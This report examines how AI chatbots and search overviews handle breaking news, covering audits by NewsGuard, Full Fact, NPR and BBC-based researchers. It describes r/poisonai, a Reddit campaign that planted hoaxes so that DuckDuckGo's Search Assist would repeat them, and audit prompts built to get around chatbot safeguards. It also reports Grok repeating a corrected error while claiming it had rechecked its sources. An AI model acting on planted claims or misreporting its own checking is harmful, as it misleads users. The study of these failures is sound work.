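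A filter that lists satirical publications would not have caught the *Cwmbran Life* story, because nearly everything else on the site was true. The system would have had to judge the individual article, and the best clue available was its publication date, 1 April. People miss such clues too, and another publication copied the story even though someone there had presumably read it.

### Newer stories, and a planted one

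Some overviews have repeated falsehoods about recent events. According to press reports, the day before the funeral of Jeff Bezos's mother in August 2025, a Google overview described who had attended, including some unexpected guests. It had apparently used outlandish rumours that were circulating before the service. Unlike the rock advice, this was a failure on live news, since no accurate account of the funeral could exist yet.

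In 2026, a search marketer noticed an error about a "March 2026 Core Update", a change to Google's ranking system that had never happened. He deliberately repeated the false claim in a LinkedIn article as a test. By his account, the article soon reached the first page of Google's results, and an AI overview presented the update as fact. Other websites then published detailed articles about it. Anyone searching for the update would have found several pages that agreed with one another but all derived from the same false claim. Ranking updates interest few people outside the industry, but the same could happen with a false report about a shooting or a resignation.

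The best-documented case of this kind involved Search Assist, an AI feature of the search engine DuckDuckGo. In June 2026 it gave an answer stating that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June and that the vice president, JD Vance, had infected him and died first, although both men were alive.

The claim began on r/poisonai, a newly formed Reddit forum of roughly 45,000 members who wrote absurd misinformation in the hope that AI systems would absorb it. The false claim that Vance had died of rabies was a favourite theme. Users mourned him in dozens of posts and kept up the pretence in the replies, so a human reader could not rely on the replies to reveal the joke. Some complained there that AI models wrongly dismissed his death as satire.

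The story then moved to WKNA49, a site that looked like a local West Virginia broadcaster's and based its article on the forum's posts. Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) describes WKNA49 as a fake news site that seems to run largely on AI. Search Assist cited the WKNA49 article together with an ABC News report about a man in Ohio who had died of rabies. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) notes that the ABC report was unrelated, and it did not mention Trump. Citing it still made the story look corroborated by a national broadcaster.

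DuckDuckGo explains on its help pages that Search Assist scans the web, writes a brief answer and always links to one or two sources. This makes answers easy to check, but it also makes missing evidence harder to notice. News sites worldwide would report the death of a US president within minutes, so a lack of coverage suggests that the claim is false. A system that looked at twenty pages about Trump from that week would have found him alive in most of them, but it could miss this evidence if it concentrated on one or two pages containing the words "Trump", "died" and "rabies".

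The wording of the search made this worse. The published screenshot shows the query "when did trump die of rabies", which has a false premise that an accurate answer had to reject. Few people would have typed those words unless they had already heard the story or were testing the system, so the answer may have misled only a small number of users.

Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, blames the error partly on the pranksters and partly on a model inventing connections between sources. The article lists the models that DuckDuckGo's AI tools use, which come from Anthropic, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but it is unclear which one wrote the answer. Retrieval was probably the main cause of the error, since it supplied only one false article and one irrelevant one. The model could still have detected that the ABC report did not support the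 claim.

DuckDuckGo replied that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked", and that the company had fixed the result and planned updates. The AI Incident Database records this response but not when the result was fixed. The press reported the error on 25 June, eighteen days after Trump's supposed death, so by then the false answer could have been available for between a few hours and two and a half weeks. No one has established when it first appeared or how many people saw it.

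The company's description was accurate, since thousands of people were trying to deceive AI systems. But they did so in public, under a name that made their purpose clear, and search engines have always dealt with people gaming their results. Blocking r/poisonai would not have been enough, because the answer cited WKNA49, not Reddit. The *Cwmbran Life* hoax also spread through a second publication, though nobody in that case was trying to fool a machine. In both cases, the claim was copied out of a setting where readers would have recognised it as a joke.

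Of the search cases with a known source, the rabies story comes closest to breaking news. Its source was at most a few weeks old and newer than any model's training data. A year earlier, before this hoax existed, DuckDuckGo could have planted a harmless false story and checked whether Search Assist repeated it, which is roughly what the search marketer did to Google.

### Which errors reach the public

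Almost everything known about these cases comes from screenshots that users chose to share and journalists chose to write about. Both groups are more likely to pick absurd errors, so the cases are not a representative sample. Gizmodo, for example, offered its readers "the strangest mistakes" that Grok had made. Some people also went looking for mistakes. Morris reproduces a post recommending a type of search as "a surefire way" to make Google's AI produce something funny. Ben Collins, who publicised the rock advice, was a co-owner of The Onion.

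Errors of this kind are also the easiest to recognise. Anyone can see that advice to eat rocks is wrong, but an overview that gives the wrong death toll for a train crash may fool every reader. The published cases therefore probably exaggerate how ridiculous AI errors are and omit many believable ones. The false missile strike is unusual among published cases because it was both plausible and noticed.

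Several articles about an error may all rest on one investigation. Quartz and Gizmodo published the same text about Grok's mistakes, word for word in places, and most coverage of the DuckDuckGo case goes back to one report by the technology site Futurism. Agreement among such articles adds little evidence, as with the dozen pages that copied the first report of the Eastholm fire.

In databases of AI incidents, the number of reports on an incident reflects journalists' interest in the story far more than the harm it could have done. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, generally accepts only incidents that have already been reported elsewhere. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1183* (2025), on Klay Thompson, rests on a single press article, and an editor created the entry sixteen months after the event. The AI Incident Database's *Report 3937* (2024) is the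 only report on the false Iranian attack. By contrast, a security robot that fell into a fountain in 2017 has 29 reports.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that automatically collects incidents from news sites and uses AI to classify them. OECD's *Grok AI Spreads False Vandalism Accusation Against NBA Star Klay Thompson* shows the limits of this approach. The summary lists damage to Thompson's reputation, and the explanation below it classifies the case as a harmful incident, even though it also states that the article reported no real-world harm. In OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), the machine-written text mentions that "a news channel" had also spread the rabies story. If this refers to WKNA49, as seems likely, the monitor's AI mistook the fake broadcaster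 for a real one.

Timing also affects how many errors are reported. The four Grok stories appeared within two weeks of the feature's launch, and the Google examples within two weeks of that product's wide release. New products may make more mistakes, but they also attract more people looking for mistakes. As with Apple's summaries, a later fall in reported errors would not prove that the software had improved.

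For the same reason, screenshots can't show whether Google was right that the vast majority of its overviews were good. A company could produce a billion sound answers and still produce enough absurd ones for many news stories. To estimate how often a system is wrong, someone has to choose the questions before seeing the answers. NPR and the rating company NewsGuard did this with 30 questions about false narratives for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

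## Audits with false claims already in circulation

Unlike screenshots, false-claim audits can produce error rates, but those rates depend heavily on which falsehoods the researchers choose and how they word the questions.

### NewsGuard's ten claims

NewsGuard has run these audits since July 2024, using its own catalogue of false claims. Its *AI False Claims Monitor* describes the method. For each audit, analysts choose ten claims on subjects such as politics, health and international affairs, and write three prompts about each, so each chatbot answers 30 prompts. A neutral prompt asks about the claim without favouring either answer. A leading prompt assumes that the claim is true and asks for more detail. A malicious prompt tries to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards.

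The analysts sort answers into three groups. A debunk refutes the claim, and a non-response takes no position, for example because the chatbot says it lacks context. An answer counts as misinformation if it repeats the claim, even with a caveat urging caution.

For the June 2025 audit in *AI False Claims Monitor*, Talbot and Olson (2025) tested 11 chatbots. That month included a war between Israel and Iran and the shooting of two state lawmakers in Minnesota. Of the 330 answers, 94 repeated a false claim, 198 debunked one and 38 were non-responses. Talbot and Olson argue that false claims spread faster than reliable information, which was often scarce or late, so the chatbots found the rumours first.

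The claim that most chatbots repeated was that a Chinese military cargo plane had switched off its transponder, the device that signals its position, and flown secretly to Iran. The evidence was a screenshot from the flight-tracking site Flightradar24 showing a plane icon above Iran. The flights belonged to Cargolux, a Luxembourg airline. NewsGuard checked the flight histories and found that none had landed in Iran or crossed its airspace, which Flightradar24 and Cargolux confirmed. Six days after the claim first appeared, NewsGuard asked the 11 chatbots whether Flightradar24's data showed that China had sent such planes, and six repeated the claim as fact.

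This example supports the explanation only in part. Six days is a long time for a breaking story, and the claim had by then spread well beyond social media. The *Telegraph* in Britain, which NewsGuard rates 75 out of 100 for reliability, and News.com.au in Australia, rated 100, had both published it. A chatbot that trusted only reputable outlets could therefore still have repeated it. The flight histories would have settled the matter, but a system that retrieves news articles may not check them, and a chatbot cannot contact the airline, as Talbot and Olson point out.

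The share of answers repeating a false claim fell from 28% in June to 20% in July. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) suggests this may be because July had fewer fast-moving events, which would mean chatbots do worse when news breaks quickly. That is plausible, but two months of audits are weak evidence for it. NewsGuard tests new claims in each audit, and with 11 chatbots, each claim accounts for 33 of the 330 answers. The drop was about 28 answers, so a single unusually difficult claim could have caused it.

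### The fall in refusals

NewsGuard's most widely quoted result comes from *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), published that September, which reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their answers in August 2025, up from 18% in August 2024. Over the same year, their non-response rate fell from 31% to zero.

Chatbots used to decline many questions about the news, often citing their training cutoff. Once they could search the web, they answered, but some of what they found was false, including propaganda that Russian and other networks had planted. NewsGuard calls this a "structural tradeoff". Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) also attributes the change to web access and to companies making their chatbots answer more prompts, but adds that both made the chatbots more accurate on some prompts.

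The audits support this. Debunks rose from 51% to 65% of answers over the same year, so the chatbots gave more true answers as well as more false ones. The table also includes the first audit, which MediaPost described in *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation*, and several that NewsGuard published under an earlier title, *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025).

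| Audit | Repeated the claim | Non-response | Debunked | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% | MediaPost |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | NewsGuard |
| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 38% | NewsGuard |
| March 2025 | 31% | 11% | 58% | NewsGuard |
| April 2025 | 28% | 13% | 58% | NewsGuard |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | Talbot and Olson |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | NewsGuard |
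| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | NewsGuard |

Non-responses fell fairly steadily, but the change in false answers depends on the starting month. August 2024 had the lowest rate of false answers in the table. Measured from July 2024 instead, the rate rose from 30% to 35% by August 2025, and measured from December 2024, it fell. Excluding non-responses, the chatbots repeated the false claim in 42% of answers in July 2024 and 35% in August 2025. The figures therefore don't clearly show that chatbots became less reliable when they did answer.

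The term "fail rate" adds to the confusion. In the monthly reports, it covers both repeated false claims and non-responses, and it fell from 49% in August 2024 to 35% a year later. NewsGuard (2025) explains this in a press release, but states in the subheading that the average fail rate had doubled, which is roughly true only of repeated false claims. The fail rate also counts a refusal as equal to a falsehood, although "I can't confirm this" may be the most accurate answer available in the first hour of a story.

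NewsGuard published each chatbot's score by name for the first time in its August 2025 audit. According to Euronews (2025), Claude repeated falsehoods in 10% of its answers and Gemini in 17%, while the AI search service Perplexity rose from 0% in 2024 to 46%. Each chatbot answered 30 prompts, so Claude gave three false answers and Gemini five. Even if the 30 answers were independent, three errors would be consistent with an underlying rate of anywhere from about 3% to 26%, so the audit does not show that Claude was better than Gemini. Perplexity's increase is too large to dismiss as chance, though the claims tested also differed between the two years.

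NewsGuard now audits chatbots quarterly. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported that 11 chatbots repeated false claims "more than 28%" of the time in January 2026, a figure that excludes refusals. NewsGuard ran the same kind of audit in May, but its public announcement, *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026*, gives no rate. NewsGuard's *August AI Risk Briefing* reported that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false claims related to China 53% of the time. This figure is not comparable with the 28% because a chatbot that refuses to discuss a claim also fails to debunk it.

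NewsGuard has a financial interest in these results. Its *Monthly AI False Claims Monitor* offers AI companies custom testing and a licence to use its catalogue of false claims. In June 2026 the company also launched a competing chatbot, which costs $6 a month and answers only from publishers that its staff have rated as reliable. In the announcement, NewsGuard (2026) said that leading models spread false claims 35% of the time, although its January audit had found a lower rate. The financial interest doesn't make the audits wrong, but the company also chooses the claims, writes the prompts and scores the answers.

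### How the wording changes the result

NewsGuard usually reports one combined figure for neutral, leading and malicious prompts, which can hide large differences between them. In April 2026, it tested Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral, on ten false claims about the war that the US and Israel had begun against Iran in February. One claim was that typhus had broken out on a French aircraft carrier. According to The Decoder's *Mistral's Le Chat spreads Iran war disinformation*, the error rate in English was 50% overall, but 10% for neutral prompts, 60% for leading ones and 80% for malicious ones.

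The 10% error rate for neutral prompts is a very rough estimate because it represents a single wrong answer across ten claims. Still, someone who simply asked Le Chat whether a rumour was true faced a much lower risk of a wrong answer than the overall rate.

Critics have objected that the leading and malicious prompts are designed to provoke falsehoods. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* calls this "a feature, not a bug", because real users bring assumptions to a chatbot and propagandists use chatbots to write their material. This is a good reason to test such prompts, but a weaker reason to average their results with those of other prompts, because a person who asks a chatbot to write a false post has not been misled by the result. Leading prompts are more relevant to breaking news because they contain a false premise, as did the search for when Trump had died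 of rabies.

NPR and NewsGuard based an experiment on 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each, the researchers wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. They left out malicious prompts. In mid-July 2026, they put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access. They also ran the questions through four search engines and collected the AI-written summaries from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo.

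NPR checked three things about each answer: whether it began with an accurate reply or challenged the premise, whether it accurately analysed the premise or the sources at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. An answer that met all three criteria counted as a debunk, one that met none was a complete failure, and any other was "muddled". On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. All six chatbots and Google's overview rejected the premise when the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

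Caveats are hard to score, as one Meta AI answer shows. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it but had been imitated in a fake video. In its sixth paragraph, the answer added that Meta AI could not find official confirmation. A careful reader would have learned something useful from this caveat, but someone who read only the first few lines would have believed the hoax.

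As a group, the search overviews did worse than the chatbots. Google's debunked most of the narratives, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's, tested a few weeks after the rabies error, fell in between. The samples were small and unequal, with Google showing an overview for 27 of the 30 questions and Bing for fewer than half.

NPR also compared the AI products with ordinary search links. For this comparison, it counted an AI answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the false narrative at all, and a results page only if every relevant link repeated the narrative. Chatbots failed less often than the links, and overviews failed more often. The standard was lenient towards search engines, because a single accurate link on the first page was enough to pass, even though a user might have clicked on a different one.

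Google objected that the questions were "rare" and that many of the failed answers contained useful context. The researchers did choose the questions for their subject rather than for how often people ask them. The audit is also a limited test of breaking news because some of the narratives were seven months old when the researchers asked about them, and NewsGuard had written a fact-check of every one. The chatbots may have had access to accurate pages that did not exist when the stories first spread.

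### A disputed retest

Researchers have argued over how much the date of a test matters. In March 2025, NewsGuard published a separate report on the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites that publish millions of articles. NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers, and concluded that the network was "grooming" AI models by flooding the web with falsehoods for the models to absorb in training or find in searches.

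Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested this explanation on 22 April 2025. They wrote 13 prompts. Five came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned claims the press had widely debunked, and five closely followed Pravda stories too obscure for anyone to have debunked publicly. They gave each of four chatbots every prompt four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers, or 5%, supported the false claim.

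Links to the Pravda network appeared in 34 answers, almost all of them to the narrow questions. Alyukov and colleagues take this as evidence of data voids, not successful grooming. On their account, a chatbot cites a propaganda site when a question is so specific that hardly any other page matches it. The two explanations can overlap, because a propagandist can deliberately write about a subject that nobody else covers, but they imply different risks. If data voids are the main cause, most people asking ordinary questions will rarely see such material. Breaking news is the exception, because it creates data voids on subjects that many people are searching for.

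Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts or its scoring scheme, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. NewsGuard generally responds to failed replications by saying that an audit repeated weeks or months later will give different results because new debunks have appeared by then.

If that is right, the same chatbot can answer a question wrongly one week and correctly the next without any change to the model. But the two Pravda studies can't show this. They used different prompts, chatbots and scoring as well as different dates, and any of these could explain part of the gap between 33% and 5%. To isolate the effect of timing, researchers would have to ask the same question before and after reliable information appears.

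### Before and after a fact-check

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began running audits of this kind in February 2026. When its reporters were about to publish a fact-check, they wrote a neutral question a reader might reasonably ask about the claim. They put it to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT, then asked again after the article appeared. For the Eastholm fire, this would be like asking whether a bomb went off while the rumour is spreading, and again once the investigators have reported.

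This design gives more direct evidence about timing than the other audits do. The claim and the question stay the same, and the two answers are only days apart. The only certain change is that the web now contains an article on that exact claim. If an answer improves and cites the article, the earlier error was probably related to what the system could find at the time.

In the first five months, Full Fact identified 39 major errors, 33 of them before publication and six afterwards. Most of the models it asked said that an AI-generated picture of a broken cabin window on a Ryanair flight was real. Grok said the same of an AI-generated image of burning ambulances belonging to a Jewish charity, after a real arson attack. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake, saying that genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated.

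The charity did not report how many questions it asked, so an error rate cannot be calculated from these 39 errors. The models gave more than 39 wrong answers, because each entry in the published list covers one claim and several entries name three or four models that got it wrong.

It is also unclear how many errors were later corrected. In the article's examples, every model that had been wrong corrected the original error on six of the 33 claims, including the Ryanair picture and the ambulances. At least one model repeated its error on five others. For instance, two Gemini models kept describing a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II space mission as real, while Grok changed its answer and used the fact-check. The article does not give the outcome for the remaining 22. Many of these may have been corrected, since they are absent from its list of later mistakes, but it is unclear from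 the article whether the reporters repeated every question.

The sixth later mistake was new. Grok had wrongly attributed a quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After the fact-check appeared, Grok corrected the attribution but wrongly said that Mamdani was not the mayor. A new article can evidently fix one part of an answer without making the rest reliable.

Some improvements could also have happened by chance, since a chatbot may answer the same question differently on two occasions. Alyukov and colleagues found that repeated answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash disagreed 17% of the time on whether a false claim was true, compared with 3–4% for the other three chatbots. Asking each question several times before publication would have shown how much the answers varied by chance. Full Fact has since started a benchmark that comes closer to this. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*,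 its staff put 22 questions to leading models every day for ten weeks, though most of the questions were about civic matters such as voter ID rather than breaking news.

When the second answer cites the fact-check, the change is unlikely to be due to chance. These cases are the best evidence that some errors come from a temporary shortage of reliable pages. The five claims on which models persisted show that publishing a correction is not always enough, because the system also has to retrieve the article and give it more weight than whatever it relied on before.

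OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had tested their models through application programming interfaces (APIs), which software developers use, instead of the apps that most people use. OpenAI added that the prompts contained links to social media posts, not the image or video files. This matters because 27 of the 33 errors before publication concerned pictures or videos. If a model could not open the link, its answer may have been based on a caption or a guess.

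Google said that the Gemini models were out of date, and that when it retested the same claims on the Gemini website, "they were consistently debunked". But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it about the results, by which time the fact-checks were generally online. The retest may show that the app now handles these claims well, but it can't show how the app would have answered on the day each claim began to spread.

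### Grok's checks in wartime

X is one of the few places to study such questions outside an experiment, because both the questions people ask Grok there and its replies are public. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, collected about 450,000 posts that Grok published between 12 and 15 June 2025, as Israel and Iran exchanged strikes. An AI classifier identified nearly 130,000 of them as related to the conflict. Almost half of these concerned misinformation and verification, such as whether a video was real.

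The researchers did not score all 130,000 posts for accuracy, so the large sample shows what people used Grok for but not how often it was right. Their evidence of errors comes from a few cases they examined closely. The most detailed case involves an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, supposedly Ben Gurion Airport near Tel Aviv, that had more than 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok 353 times to ask about the video, and Grok replied 312 times.

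Grok's replies contradicted one another, sometimes within the same minute. Some called the video fake, some said strikes had damaged the airport, and others placed the scene in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Grok claimed that text in the video read "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", but the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. Before X displayed a correction, 31% of the replies said Tel Aviv's airport had been damaged.

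That correction was a Community Note, a short comment written and rated by volunteers that X shows under a misleading post if enough raters find it helpful. DFRLab found the note in a screenshot from 2:39 pm. Grok began citing it at 2:40 and used it 67 times as evidence that the video was not authentic. Its replies became more accurate, although some still called the footage real. As with Full Fact's before-and-after answers, the change followed a specific correction, but here it took about a minute and is visible in hundreds of replies.

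The case also exposes a weakness in other audits. NewsGuard collects one answer from each chatbot for each of its 30 prompts. If an auditor had asked Grok about the airport only once, chance would have determined whether it appeared to accept the false claim. However, the 312 replies all concern one video, so they are evidence about only one falsehood. In more than 170 replies about a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent, Grok consistently said that it could not verify the claim.

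Accurate news sometimes made a fake more convincing. When users asked about an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, Grok called the video real and cited genuine reports from CNN, CBS News and *Newsweek* about Iranian strikes. The reports confirmed that there had been strikes, but not that the video showed one. Retrieving more reliable articles would not have prevented the error, because the articles Grok cited were already correct.

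Grok made a similar error after a large fire beside Glasgow Central Station on 8 March 2026, during the later war between Iran and the US and Israel. A verified account on X posted video of the fire with a caption that fitted the war news but falsely placed the fire in Tel Aviv after an Iranian missile attack. According to RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*, Grok told a user that the video showed "a major blaze in a Tel Aviv building" and that this was consistent with reports of debris from Iranian missiles.

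Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* matched the video to footage from Glasgow that the BBC had also used. It reports that Grok repeatedly told another user that a genuine photograph of the fire was AI-generated. Grok later replied with an apology for misidentifying the video.

Before that, Grok had changed its answer to a house fire in Tel Aviv in 2024. When Full Fact asked the other systems, ChatGPT dated the footage to 26 October 2024 and named a street in Tel Aviv, and a Gemini model also dated it to October 2024. Three systems are unlikely to have produced the same wrong year independently. They may have drawn on the same mistaken post, or one may have drawn on another's public answer, but nobody has established which. A user who checked a second chatbot would have seen the wrong date apparently confirmed.

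Corrections did not always help in this war. Grok said real footage of burning drainage canals in Tehran showed a 2017 wildfire in California. Users attached notes to its reply, and Nikita Bier, X's head of product, told it to revise its answer based on a Community Note. Grok repeated the error and said it had checked its sources again.

### What people ask about

NewsGuard's audits test chatbots only on false claims, so they cannot detect errors such as calling the Tehran footage old. A chatbot that denied every rumour would earn a perfect score, even though it would also deny true reports of strikes, resignations and deaths, which can sound just as improbable in the first hour.

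Wack and Warren (2026) show how much this omission matters in *Fact-check?*. They took a 10% random sample of posts from January and February 2026 in which users asked Grok whether something on X was true, using phrases such as "is this true" and "factcheck this". Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 of the posts users asked about, and judged 51.4% of them true. If that share is roughly right, a chatbot that denied everything would be wrong on about half of the posts people ask about.

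The 51.4% figure is based on Grok's verdicts, which can be wrong. To check them, Wack and Warren had a search-based Perplexity model judge a sample of the posts. Where it could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. Two models can make the same mistake, as the Glasgow fire showed, but even if a fair number of Grok's verdicts were wrong, many of the posts people doubt would still be true.

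The same data suggest that the airport video was unusual in receiving a correction that Grok could cite. Only 3.3% of the 29,294 posts in the final sample displayed a Community Note. *Asking Grok* (2026) also found little overlap between the posts that people ask Grok about and those that Community Notes cover. NewsGuard and Full Fact, by contrast, select claims that they have investigated themselves. Their audits show how a system responds to such falsehoods, but not how often it misleads ordinary users, who may ask about true reports or about rumours that nobody checks.

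Answers to the questions people really ask would be harder to score. Wack and Warren cite a study by Renault and colleagues in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts that users had asked about. An earlier model, Grok 3, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, but the fact-checkers agreed with each other only 59.3% of the time.

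## Tests with ordinary news questions

Some tests take published news stories and ask chatbots what a reader might want to know, such as where peace talks will take place or how many people died in an earthquake. Unlike false-claim audits, which start from a rumour, these tests can catch errors that no rumour caused, and they give a better idea of how often chatbots are right about the news in general.

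### Same-day questions from BBC stories

Suzgun and colleagues ran the most detailed of these tests in February 2026. On each of 14 days, they collected the top fifteen stories from six BBC services, which publish in English (for the US and Canada), French (for Africa), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Each service has its own local journalists, so the stories are not translations of a single English feed. Gemini 3 Flash, itself one of the models tested, turned each day's stories into 25 questions per service, or 2,100 in all.

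Every question asked for one specific detail and offered five possible answers. For example, an English question from the first day asked which city would host the second round of peace talks between Ukraine and Russia. The wrong answers were designed to be tempting, for instance by giving a figure close to the right one. The researchers told the models the date, left web search on and aimed to ask at 3 pm local time in each region, usually within hours of the BBC's report.

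| Model | All six services | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 96.6% | 90.0% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 96.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 95.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 88.6% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% |

At these rates, Gemini 3 Flash would answer about one question in 22 incorrectly, and GPT-5 about one in seven. The researchers included GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, for comparison.

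An earlier live test, RealTimeQA, took about ten questions a week from English-language news quizzes. When it began in 2022, the best systems with access to outside sources got roughly 60% right. By 2024 the best systems scored in the low 80s, so chatbots have clearly improved at this kind of task, though the questions in the two tests differ too much for an exact comparison.

### Accuracy without answer options

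People who ask a chatbot about the news do not normally give it five answers to choose from. To see how much the options helped, Suzgun and colleagues tested the models on one more day of questions in April 2026, with and without the options. Accuracy fell 16–17 percentage points, from 86.9% with the options to about 70–71% without them. The drop was about 11 points for each of the two Gemini models and about 22 for GPT-4o mini. The models ranked in the same order either way.

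One of the published answers shows how multiple-choice options can lead a model to the right answer despite errors in its working. The question was about the rate of gun licences in British Columbia in 2023. GPT-5 found that the province had 357,053 licences, divided this by a 2019 population figure and arrived at about 6,050 per 100,000 people, although those two numbers give about 6,960. It then chose the correct option, 6,240. Without the options, it would probably have given the user a wrong figure.

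The lower scores are therefore a better guide to ordinary use. But they come from a single day, and three AI models graded the answers. Real questions are also likely to be vaguer than the test questions, which named the event and stated the date.

### The Hindi gap

Average accuracy was between 88.9% and 91.3% for five of the services but 79.3% for Hindi, and every model did worst in Hindi. Suzgun and colleagues argue that the models often failed to find the relevant Hindi article and answered from an English page on the same subject. English Wikipedia was the most cited source for Hindi questions, ahead of every Hindi news outlet. The researchers do not think comprehension was the problem, because the models wrote fluent Hindi.

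For example, one question was what percentage of the world's merchant mariners are Indian. The BBC's Hindi story gave 7%. GPT-5 answered 10%, which is within the 10–12% range given in English-language maritime reports. The question did not mention the BBC, so a user might reasonably have accepted either figure.

The preference for English sources cannot explain the whole gap. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, notes that nine of the ten most-cited websites in the full study were mainly in English. The models relied on English pages for Arabic, Russian and Turkish questions too, yet got about 90% of those right. Search engines may index pages in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, less thoroughly.

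Two features of the test probably also widened the gap. BBC Hindi publishes more local, transport and education stories, and the models did worse on these in every language. The researchers also sent all their questions from servers in the US, where search engines may favour English results, so a user in Delhi might get better answers. Still, the first reports of an accident in an Indian town may appear only in Hindi, and a system that searches mainly in English could miss them.

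### Why the answers were wrong

The six models gave 1,497 wrong answers. Three AI models sorted them into eight categories, with these results:

| Type of error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Found nothing relevant, or too little | 38.8% |
| Found a related source with different details | 32.7% |
| Found the right information but submitted a faulty answer | 9.2% |
| Overrode the evidence with its own reasoning or beliefs | 8.2% |
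| Attached a fact to the wrong person, place or organisation | 4.5% |
| Misread the right source | 3.3% |
| Confused dates or used outdated information | 1.8% |
| Dropped or misapplied a qualifier | 1.5% |

The top two categories make up more than 70% of the errors. In the second, the model often correctly answers a different question from the one asked. One question, based on a BBC French service story about Anta Madjiguène Ndiaye, a Senegalese captive who became a landowner in Florida, asked how large a land grant she had administered from 1813. Grok 4 found two grants from that year, one of 5 acres and a later one of 350 acres. Five acres is about 2.02 hectares, the BBC's figure. Grok's source was sound, but it converted the larger grant instead, correctly got about 141 hectares and chose that option.

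With breaking news, the two facts may be versions of the same figure from different days. BBC Arabic reported that floods had forced Moroccan authorities to evacuate about 180,000 people from Ksar el-Kebir. GPT-5 cited two articles that gave the number as 50,000, perhaps because they were published earlier in the evacuation. That number was not among the options, and GPT-5 chose 10,000, which neither article appears to have supported.

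The 1.8% for confused dates probably understates how often timing caused errors, because an answer based on an older article usually counts as one from a source with different details. Suzgun and colleagues acknowledge this.

When a model cannot find a detail, it may infer a plausible one. After a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Gemini 3 Pro was asked when a local councillor had been able to confirm that his wife was safe. It found that the lockdown had begun at 13:20 and that the police had evacuated the building more than two hours later. From this it inferred that he had heard at about 15:30, a time no witness had given. According to the BBC, he heard nothing until after 17:00.

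Only 23 errors involved a dropped qualifier, although such omissions were central to several of Apple's false notification summaries. Apple's model had to shorten whatever notifications arrived, while these chatbots had to find one detail and choose it from a list, so they had fewer chances to drop a word like "suspect". Gemini 3 Flash also removed some qualifiers when it wrote the questions. For example, the BBC had reported that a Canadian television series cost "less than C$5m" per episode, but the answer recorded as correct was C$5m.

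These categories are approximate. The three AI models that classified the errors all agreed on only 54.5% of them, and where all three disagreed, a preset order of priority decided the label. A retrieval failure may also originate with the answering model, since it often chooses the search terms and the results. Even so, only 49 of the 12,600 answers were classified as misreading the right source, which suggests that the answering models seldom misinterpreted a relevant article once they had it.

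### Switching off search

Accuracy on the English questions fell by 31 to 46 percentage points without web search, which supports this explanation. Grok 4's accuracy fell the most, from fewer than one error per 25 questions to about 12. Its high score evidently depended heavily on its search system.

Search helped less in Hindi, where GPT-5 gained only about 15 points from it, compared with 31 in English. This fits the view that the Hindi gap comes largely from retrieval, since the models did about as well in Hindi as in English without search.

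### Questions with a false premise

In the second manipulation, Suzgun and colleagues changed the questions. Over four days, they used Gemini 3 Flash to write 100 English questions that each altered one fact in a real story, for example by crediting a figure to the wrong organisation. They added a sixth option, such as "insufficient information" or "none of the above", and tested four models that had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions from the same days.

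| Model | Noticed the false premise | Chose the correct option |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | about 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

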